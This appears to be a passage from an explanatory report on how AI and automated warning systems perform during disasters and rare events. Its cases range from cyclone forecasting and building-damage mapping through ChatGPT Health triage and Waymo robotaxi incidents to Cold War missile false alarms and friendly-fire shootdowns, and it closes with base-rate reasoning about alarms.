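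The score rose from just under 0.3 for the earlier models to 0.5, which still means one false alarm or miss for every correct warning. The system's developers did most of the evaluation, but staff of the US National Hurricane Center took part, and the center's forecasters began using the system during the 2025 season.

### Mapping damaged buildings

After a hurricane or an earthquake, emergency managers need to know which buildings are damaged and how badly. Programs can grade this damage in images from satellites, aircraft or drones, usually on a four-step scale from no damage to destroyed. Accuracy is a poor measure of these programs, just as average error was for the dam's controller. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that a program that always answers "no damage" could be 75% accurate without finding any damaged buildings.

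Grading building damage is much harder for a program when the disaster was absent from its training data. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) compared programs' performance on familiar and unfamiliar disasters. On unfamiliar ones, they recognised undamaged and destroyed buildings almost as well, but their performance fell by roughly 20% on minor damage and by about half on major damage.

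Other programs have failed on destroyed buildings too. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) tested a program on Hurricane Ida and an earthquake in Turkey, using a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. The program scored 89 for finding buildings after the hurricane and 84 after the earthquake, but only 20 and 0.02 for grading the damage. The 0.02 overstates the failure, because the combined score falls to almost nothing if the program fails on any one grade. For the earthquake it scored 97 on undamaged buildings, 0 on minor damage, 3 on major damage and 18 on destroyed buildings, which would still be too low to be much help to a rescue team.

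Scores dropped similarly in the BRIGHT Challenge, a 2026 competition. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) reports that every team did far worse on two disasters that had been hidden from them. The leaders' scores fell by 70% to 86%, and the team that had won on familiar disasters went from 0.513 to 0.069, where 1 is perfect. The competition's format probably caused some of this fall, since teams could try up to 20 entries a day on the familiar images and keep what worked. The runner-up had tested for this problem before the final by keeping a whole disaster out of its training data, and its score fell from 0.267 to 0.148 in that check.

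It isn't clear whether simpler programs cope better with new disasters. In *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025), ChangeMamba, a powerful program, did best on familiar disasters but poorly on new ones, where a simpler program beat it. The paper suggests that ChangeMamba had memorised details of particular places. But *BRIGHT* (2025), which introduced a different collection of images, ranked ChangeMamba first on both familiar and new disasters.

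### Drones after Hurricanes Debby and Helene

All these tests used images researchers had prepared in advance. In 2024, emergency crews in Florida flew drones after Hurricanes Debby and Helene, and researchers at Texas A&M University ran a damage-grading program on the pictures. *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first known use of such a drone-based system in a real response. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) reports that the program graded 222 buildings after Debby and 193 after Helene.

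Much of the trouble came from low image resolution rather than the storm damage. The crew at Dekle Beach had a poor wireless connection, so it shrank its images to send them sooner. Each pixel then covered about 25 cm of ground, compared with 1.65 cm at another site. The researchers judged the resulting grades invalid and did not pass them on. When they later ran the program on the full-size images, 82.6% of the buildings got a different grade.

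The program also needs a map of building outlines, which often doesn't line up with the photographs. Correcting the outlines at Dekle Beach changed 39.1% of the grades. The second paper calls this a performance loss of at least 39.1%, but Manzini and colleagues measured how often two sets of grades differed, not how many were correct.

The program's speed mattered little, because the images took about a day to reach the researchers. After Helene, someone carried one set to the emergency managers by hand, and the program could not process it until the drone crews had gone home. During Debby, an operations centre had only one specialist who could read the digital maps, and he or she was soon overloaded. The researchers responded by adding plain lists with street addresses.

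A related program for finding damaged roads helped more. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) reports that the program covered about three square miles in five minutes on a desktop computer, and that it was useful early on, when responders knew little. They went straight to the places it flagged and largely ignored the roads it marked as clear. They could therefore rule out a false alarm with a quick look, but might not have discovered a missed washout until someone drove into it.

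### Sepsis alerts and the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. Many hospitals use programs that monitor patients' records and alert staff when sepsis seems likely. Some evidence suggests that alerts help. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts than without them. The studies covered different kinds of alerts, so the benefit isn't specific to machine learning. Hospitals that introduce alerts may also improve their care in other ways at the same time.

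A medical alert can be useful even when most of its warnings are false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) followed a program through 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. The program caught 62% of the sepsis cases, or about 650. It also wrongly flagged 12.4% of the much larger number of stays without sepsis, or about 3,800, so staff got about six false alerts for every true one.

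The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals. Sepsis programs built before 2020, such as the one from Epic, a maker of hospital record software, were trained on data from people without the new disease. COVID-19 can cause fever and fast breathing, which are also signs of sepsis. If such patients had doubled the share of stays wrongly flagged, from 12.4% to about 25%, with everything else unchanged, the hospital in the 2026 evaluation would have had about 7,700 false alerts, and only one alert in 13 would have been correct. Switching the program off would have ended the interruptions, but staff would also have lost the 650 correct alerts.

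A hospital in that position would see more alerts, but the increase alone would not prove that the program had become less accurate. Severe COVID-19 can lead to sepsis, so some of the extra alerts might be correct. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alert counts before and during the pandemic, and the same caution applies to those counts.

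### ChatGPT Health and the decision to seek help

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health advice to the public. Within weeks, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York had tested it on triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care. Their study in *Nature Medicine*, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), used 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, producing 960 answers. The versions varied details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care (TechBriefly, 2026). Three physicians set the correct urgency using medical guidelines.

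ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of the non-urgent cases as more urgent, but did well on the two levels in between, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a comment from the American Academy of Family Physicians. Answers that tend towards the middle of a scale would produce this pattern. The cyclone forecasts similarly tended towards storms of ordinary strength, though the causes may be quite different.

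Ramaswamy told Digital Health that the tool performed well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but struggled where the danger was less obvious. It advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. NDTV (2026) reports that it also showed crisis alerts inconsistently to users who described suicidal thoughts.

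Missing medical knowledge doesn't fully explain these errors. Digital Health Insights reports that in one case of early respiratory failure, ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation but still told the patient to wait. A user would have had to read the explanation to see the warning, and then decide whether to follow it or the recommendation.

Isaac Kohane, a medical informatics researcher at Harvard, drew a broader conclusion, telling TechTarget that in 2026 language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes". The study supports this for one product soon after its launch, and developers have since released much stronger general models. The 52% also depends on which emergencies the researchers chose, since a set with more strokes would have given a lower figure. The 960 answers come from only 60 cases, so they carry less information than answers about 960 different patients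 would. Measuring how much harm the advice does would also require knowing what the same people would have done without it.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Rarity alone does not explain these results. AI models now track tropical cyclones better than the best physics-based set does, although Chalumeau and colleagues note that cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations. ChatGPT Health misjudged most of the minor complaints in the test, even though such complaints are common.

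AI systems did well when a task depended on familiar features of a disaster, like the ordinary large-scale winds that steer a great storm or the roof and outline of a building in an earthquake zone. They had more trouble with what made the event extreme, such as the peak wind or the degree of damage.

Better training has narrowed that gap in weather forecasting. WeatherNext Cyclones learned from detailed histories of past storms, and the newer heat models learned to give a range of outcomes instead of an average. Both had decades of relevant examples, because the physics of a storm or a heatwave is much the same everywhere. Buildings, cameras and types of damage differ more from one disaster to the next, and examples from the new disaster help only a little. In tests for *BRIGHT*, a small number of labelled buildings from the new disaster raised ChangeMamba's score from 39% to 43%, while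 programs typically reached 48% to 52% on familiar disasters. Somebody also has to label those buildings in the first hours of the response.

Hurricane forecasters can also compare several independent forecasts. Alet and colleagues calculated that adding WeatherNext Cyclones to the National Hurricane Center's usual blend of models would have improved its track forecasts by 28% on average and its wind forecasts by 6%. The physics-based models remained useful in the blend because they tend to go wrong on different occasions from the AI model. If one model predicts that a storm will weaken while the others predict that it will strengthen, the forecaster knows to look more closely. Someone at home whose breathing is getting worse may have no other advice to compare with a chatbot's advice to wait.

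## What happened when driverless cars met emergencies?

A driverless taxi can call on a trained person for help, while someone who consults a chatbot at home has to judge its advice alone. Robotaxis are the best-documented case of an AI system with remote human support meeting situations its designers did not fully foresee. Most of the record concerns Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), Waymo had driverless cars in 11 US cities by July 2026.

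A Waymo car drives itself, but when its software can't interpret a scene with confidence, it can send a question to a remote worker, who replies with information or advice but does not steer. In the two such cases with the most detailed public accounts, the car's default was to wait for a reply.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo driverless cars stopped at unlit traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of an intersection, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

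Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars sent so many requests at once that they backed up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

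Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the outage itself, which is plausible, since the police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections. Its account doesn't give the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the delays, but invented numbers can show how such a backlog grows. Suppose 20 remote workers each need half a minute to answer a request. Together they can clear 40 a minute, which is ample on a day with 10 requests a minute. If a blackout raises the rate to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute:

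requests waiting = (60 − 40) × minutes since the blackout began

Even with every worker as quick and accurate as on a normal day, 200 requests are waiting after ten minutes, and a car that joins the queue then will wait five minutes for its turn. After half an hour, 600 are waiting and the delay is 15 minutes. Even if new requests then drop to 30 a minute, the workers will need an hour to clear the backlog.

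A company can staff for average demand when cars run into trouble independently of one another, but during a blackout much of the fleet needs help with the same problem at once. In the example, ten more workers could keep up with the requests, but they would have little to do on most other days. Removing a third of the requests would also prevent the queue. Waymo took a similar approach by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively".

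Whether that makes the cars safer depends on how often the remote workers had been correcting them. If the workers nearly always approved what the car planned to do, the checks mainly caused delays. If they stopped one bad crossing in 50, the update removes a useful check at intersections full of confused drivers. The figure of 7,000 crossings isn't enough to tell which is true, because Waymo does not say how many a person had to approve, or what the cars would have done otherwise.

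In a later incident, heavy traffic after fireworks immobilised many cars at once. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that cars got stuck near San Francisco's Presidio park on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. The traffic lights weren't the problem that night, so the incident didn't test the outage update.

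### The school bus and the wrong answer

In San Francisco the human answers came late. In Austin, Texas, three weeks later, an answer was wrong.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Texas stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. State law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car then sent remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

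The car's default action was correct, but the human worker's answer led it to commit a violation. If the worker had not answered, the car might have held up traffic but would probably have stayed behind the line until the bus left. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its report in March. The remedy would be different training or more time if the worker misread a clear picture, or a better video link if the picture was poor.

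Nobody crashed. Five other passenger vehicles, presumably driven by people, also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

Other Waymos had passed stopped school buses because of a software fault. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 cases by early December 2025. In one, a pupil had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, that some of its cars had stopped for a bus and then set off again too soon.

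The filing also gives a cause, which *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes at length. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was yielding to a stopped bus, its software could determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The rules to yield and to avoid obstructing are both sensible and usually don't conflict. A car should get out of the way of a moving bus, but doing so at a stopped bus with flashing lights may endanger a child.

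### Did the fix work?

Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The wrong answer in Austin came after both dates. Another passing occurred there on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB is also investigating it, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

In November 2026 NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March.

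These facts show that the update did not end the problem, but they are weaker evidence that it had no effect. The faulty software entered service on 20 August 2025, about three months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the start of the inquiry. Most of the incidents could therefore fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped. School districts and regulators were probably watching more closely by then, too. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, since a citation requires someone to report the car and the police to act, and schools are closed for much of the summer. Incidents per school day, or per encounter with a stopped bus, would be a better measure.

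A software update meant to stop cars from setting off too early would also not have prevented the January incident, in which the car followed a person's mistaken reply. NHTSA therefore has to find out why the later incidents happened, as well as how many there were.

### Cars in the way of emergency crews

At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked the street in front of an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in central Austin. The car was on its way to collect a passenger, according to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*. Waymo said the car immediately began a U-turn to clear the way, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. A bystander's video shows it creeping forward without clearing the road. A police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers, then got in and drove it to a nearby parking garage.

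The man waiting for the car said it had blocked emergency vehicles for a couple of minutes. Robert Luckritz, who heads the ambulance service, told CBS News that "we were on scene within 57 seconds" and that he didn't believe the car had affected any patient. Both statements could be true if another crew arrived first, although neither report includes that detail. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, adds that firefighters reported up to five more Waymos obstructing the area over the next 20 minutes. If this second-hand account is correct, moving one car did not end the obstruction.

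A driverless car also got in the way of emergency crews in Dallas, after a gas explosion in an apartment building killed people there. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes police video of a deputy constable who had to get into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the crews' way. In both cities, an officer with other work to do ended the blockage. Remote staff may help a car interpret a scene, but when they can't move it quickly enough, the people handling the emergency have to do it.

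In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with the police and other emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter doesn't name a company, but Axios judged Waymo the obvious target.

The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases". He is right about a fleet, even though any one car seldom meets such a scene. Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to regulator figures reported by NPR. At an invented rate of one emergency scene every 50,000 miles, the fleet would meet 40 a week. Most would be routine emergencies in Howitt and Leonard's sense, so Waymo can collect examples of them. It may be harder to prepare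 the cars for crews who improvise with whatever vehicles, cones and hand signals they have.

Reports of such encounters continued after the letter. On 14 September 2026 an empty Waymo got into a slow standoff with an Austin fire engine trying to enter a hotel driveway, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*. The evidence is thin, since it is a car-enthusiast site's account of a hotel guest's video.

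On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were slowing all the traffic on a freeway near San Francisco so that others could clear debris, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. A driverless Waymo tried to pass the patrol cars. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers used their vehicles to block it, after which it stayed back with the other traffic. The Highway Patrol confirmed the main facts. A human driver might grow impatient behind a patrol car, but would be more likely to understand why it was weaving across the lanes.

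### California's new rules

A California law that took effect on 1 July 2026 addresses the problem of reaching someone who can move a driverless car. Section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires companies that run these cars to keep a telephone line open for emergency officials and answer calls within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice link that lets a nearby official reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

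Officials can also send an "emergency geofencing message", which marks out an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. A company then has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet", but this section of the law sets no deadline for all the cars to leave. Centrum.cz overstates the rule as a duty to get the cars out within two minutes.

Some commenters on draft regulations from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected that the wording demanded more than the law did, and the DMV changed its definition to match the law. But California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that, under the final regulations, cars inside the area must leave, no more may enter, and the department may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars do not comply.

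The same rules would have helped only partly in Austin in March. A direction sent after two minutes comes too late for medics who arrive in 57 seconds. It could still keep other robotaxis away from the ambulances that follow, and it would bar a car from collecting a passenger beside a shooting. A moving traffic break is harder to mark on a map, and on 6 November the Highway Patrol had not been in contact with Waymo.

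The 30-second limit would not have prevented the backlog in the blackout either, because it applies to calls from emergency officials, not to the cars' requests for confirmation. A company could answer every firefighter on time while hundreds of its cars waited.

Other parts of the regulations come closer to addressing that problem. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to monitor the link between car and remote staff, have a backup network, and explain what a car will do if the link fails. Companies must also report when cars become immobilised, which would give the public the kind of figures missing from Waymo's account of the blackout. The regulations also set training and licensing requirements for remote staff. US senator Ed Markey (2026) had complained in a letter to NHTSA that standards for these workers varied widely between companies.

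These rules apply only in California, and the school-bus and ambulance incidents described above took place in Texas.

Waymo has dealt with two other dangers by limiting where and when its cars drive. After finding that a car might slow down but still enter standing water on a faster road, it tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to an NHTSA recall notice. It also restricted freeway driving because cars might enter closed construction zones and continue at speed, according to another NHTSA notice. Such limits work for dangers a company can foresee, like heavy rain, but are less useful for unexpected ones, like a gas explosion two streets away.

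### Fewer crashes on average

Still, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body, reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over nearly 50 million miles of driving. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

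Records for human drivers contain crashes that people reported to the police, while companies also report trivial bumps. For the study *Rise of the machines*, researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted only 22% of the crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. Another team might judge differently, but it would have to find more than three times as many reportable Waymo crashes to erase Waymo's advantage. Streetsblog USA (2026) puts that advantage at 76% in Phoenix and only 35% in San Francisco, and suggests that differences in what counts as reportable may explain the gap.

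The data end in December 2024, before the blackout and the Austin incidents. If the same rates held at 2 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have between five and six fewer crashes a week than human drivers over the same distance. That would be a large benefit, even after accounting for a few blocked roads.

But the crash rate could not have revealed most of the failures in San Francisco and Austin. A car that waits at a dark traffic light, blocks an ambulance or drives past a school bus does not raise the crash rate if it hits no one. If a blocked ambulance reaches a patient too late, no crash report mentions the car. Like the dam controller's average error, the crash rate mostly reflects ordinary conditions, where driverless cars have a clear advantage over people because they never get tired or drunk.

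Remote help has the same uneven record. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote worker called the emergency services and then guided the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The child had minor injuries. Unlike the staff in the blackout, the worker had one stationary car to deal with and a few moments to think.

Nobody has yet shown that driverless cars obstruct emergency crews more often per mile than human drivers do. NHTSA gave no rate in its letter, and human drivers also block ambulances and pass school buses, as five apparently did in Austin. A human driver is usually easier to move, though, because an officer can shout or wave. California's immobilisation reports could provide the data on driverless cars, but a comparison would also need a count of the human drivers who got in the way.

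## How have automated warning and air-defence systems reacted wrongly?

Armed forces relied on machines to detect danger long before robotaxis existed, and their crews often have only minutes or seconds to check an alarm. In the four cases below, from 1979 to 2003, either the machine or the people using it got a warning wrong. Engineers wrote these systems' rules by hand rather than using machine learning, so the failures show which problems can occur without it.

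### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the United States watched for Soviet missiles. Infrared satellites looked for the heat of rocket motors, and radars tracked the missiles. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, analysed the data in Colorado and sent the results to three other command posts, including that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. If the data looked threatening, duty officers held a conference call. A more serious call, the threat assessment conference, brought in senior commanders. A third kind would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

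On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, although no sensor had detected any, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Its *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) explains that software simulating a Soviet attack, meant for testing NORAD's computers, had somehow reached the live display. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD needed eight to be confident there was no attack.

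NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the alarm was very probably false. They had also asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for it. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Nobody established exactly what had gone wrong. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

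The next alarm, which had a simpler cause, began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. After a while, the Pentagon's display also showed submarine-launched missiles.

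A 46-cent chip had failed in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

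Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers differed between posts and did not follow the pattern of a real attack. The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. A NORAD timeline held by the National Security Archive shows that it began ten minutes after the first conference call and lasted eight minutes. But such a conference triggered its own precautions, and another aircraft, the Pacific Command's airborne command post, took off.

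Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. It reproduced the false data, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. SAC then instructed its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. GAO was less reassuring, telling Congress in 1985 that US forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions", but it was judging the risk of reacting too early rather than the risk of war. Starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, and the senators thought it prudent when the aircraft might have only minutes to escape. They worried more that if stray data came just before a real attack,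 crews busy looking for a computer fault might not recognise the attack in time.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new Soviet satellite system. The system raised an alarm for one US missile launch, then for four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, attribute the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The designers had anticipated ordinary reflections, so they had the satellites view American missile fields at a shallow angle, where the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. This precaution could fail near the autumn equinox, when the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. The glare looked like the hot gas from a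 rocket to the infrared sensor.

The warning had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). Petrov had to advise whether it was real, and within minutes he reported a malfunction. He believed the United States would begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, so five missiles made no sense to him. The very high confidence level the system reported also made him suspicious. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him as saying that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he wasn't sure this was possible in the conditions that night. Chatham House adds that he had spent several weeks debugging the system's main computer and later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50.

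Petrov also had no confirmation from radar, but this was only limited evidence of a false alarm. Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet ground radars could give up to 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. In a real attack, the radars would have detected nothing for about the first 15 minutes. His best argument was the small number of missiles, but it relied on an assumption about American plans that he couldn't check. A sudden strike on the Soviet leadership, which Moscow feared at the time, might have begun with only a few missiles. Petrov was right, but another competent officer with the same information could have decided differently.

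Even a wrong report from Petrov might not have started a war. According to Chatham House, historians generally think Soviet policy was to retaliate once an attack was under way, rather than on a warning alone. A wrong report would have left his superiors with less time and worse information, but they would still have had to decide what to do.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. Unlike the warning system in Petrov's case, the cruiser's Aegis system, which links its radar to its missiles, gave correct information. It tracked the airliner as climbing, but members of the crew reported that the plane was descending towards the ship. The captain took it for an attacking Iranian fighter and ordered his crew to fire, and all 290 people on board the airliner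 died.

The crew that shot down flight 655 needed to recheck the altitude readings from Aegis and believe them. A habit of doubting the computer would have served an officer well in Petrov's bunker, but more doubt about Aegis would not have saved the airliner. The case also does not show that the computer should have decided alone, because a rule against firing at climbing aircraft would have spared flight 655 but would not have protected an airliner coming in to land.

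### Patriot batteries in a sky full of friendly aircraft

In March 2003, in the first days of the US-led invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that the battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The soldiers thought a missile was coming for them and followed the computer's recommendation to fire.

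Other safeguards had already failed. Either the jet's friend-or-foe transponder was not sending the signal that should have identified it as friendly, or the battery could not receive it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers saw only part of what was happening in the air around them. In a later incident, a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The operator approved the recommendation to fire without examining the evidence himself, and the pilot died.

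The army had deployed the Patriots in the expectation of heavy missile attacks, which would leave little time for human checks. But according to a Pentagon advisory panel, the first 30 days brought only nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter, and 41,000 aircraft flights, or about 4,600 flights for every attack. If every flight had passed within range of a Patriot battery, and the system had mistaken one in 4,600 for a missile, it would have reported about as many false missile attacks as real ones.

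This was a distribution shift, even though the Patriot had not learned from data. The same error rate would have mattered much less in a sky with many missiles and almost no friendly aircraft.

The army later required its crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles in manual mode, with a person deciding when to fire. Crews could still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically did. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so a jet misclassified in the same way could still be fired on automatically.

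### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

The Patriot figures are one example of a general problem. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day, d the share of attacks that a system detects, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. Then:

chance that an alarm is real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose the chance of an attack is one in a million per day, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Over a million days, or more than 2,700 years, there would be about one attack and 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be real, even though the detection and false-alarm rates both seem excellent. Detecting every attack would hardly change this. Cutting false alarms to one day in 10,000 would raise the chance that an alarm is real to about one in a hundred.

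The American system gave alarms more often than this invented one. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conference calls about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, or about one every four days. Four incidents in 1979 and 1980, none of them an attack, led to threat assessment conferences, which is still several times the rate in the example.

Besides the test data and the chip, the causes of those four false alarms were a Soviet training launch on an unusual path and a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit. The rocket led to a four a.m. phone call on 3 October 1979 to Colonel William Odom, a White House aide. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records that he later said the call had made him wonder how to use his "remaining four or five minutes". Earlier, in 1960, a new radar in Greenland had reported a missile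 attack after picking up echoes from the moon. Engineers can guard against each of these causes once they know about it, but the next false alarm may have a cause that nobody has thought of.

Even an alarm with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real may justify starting the bombers' engines, since this only uses fuel and interrupts the crews' sleep, but launching nuclear missiles on the same evidence would be indefensible.

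The calculation also depends on p, the chance of an attack that day, which rises in a crisis. If p is one in a thousand, the same alarm has about an even chance of being real. An officer may be right to take an alarm more seriously in a tense week than in a quiet one. But if he overestimates the danger, he will find a false alarm more convincing than he should. Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, thinking it was an American spy plane.

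### When a second sensor helps

Suppose a command treats a warning as serious only if two sensors give an alarm on the same day, and each is as good as the one in the example. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one makes a false alarm from the other no more likely. Both will then give a false alarm on one day in a million (0.001 × 0.001), which is as rare as an attack, so a double alarm is real about half the time. With a third independent sensor, a triple alarm is real 99.9% of the time. But because every sensor has to detect the attack, the share of attacks missed rises from 1% with one sensor to 2% with two and 3% with three.

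Most of the benefit disappears if even a few false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors:

| Share of each sensor's false alarms with a common cause | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 2 |
| 1% | about 1 in 12 |
| 10% | about 1 in 100 |
| All | about 1 in 1,000 |

Infrared satellites and radar were a good combination for the American system because they rely on different physics. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar echo. Hart and Goldwater called this cross-check a critical feature of the system.

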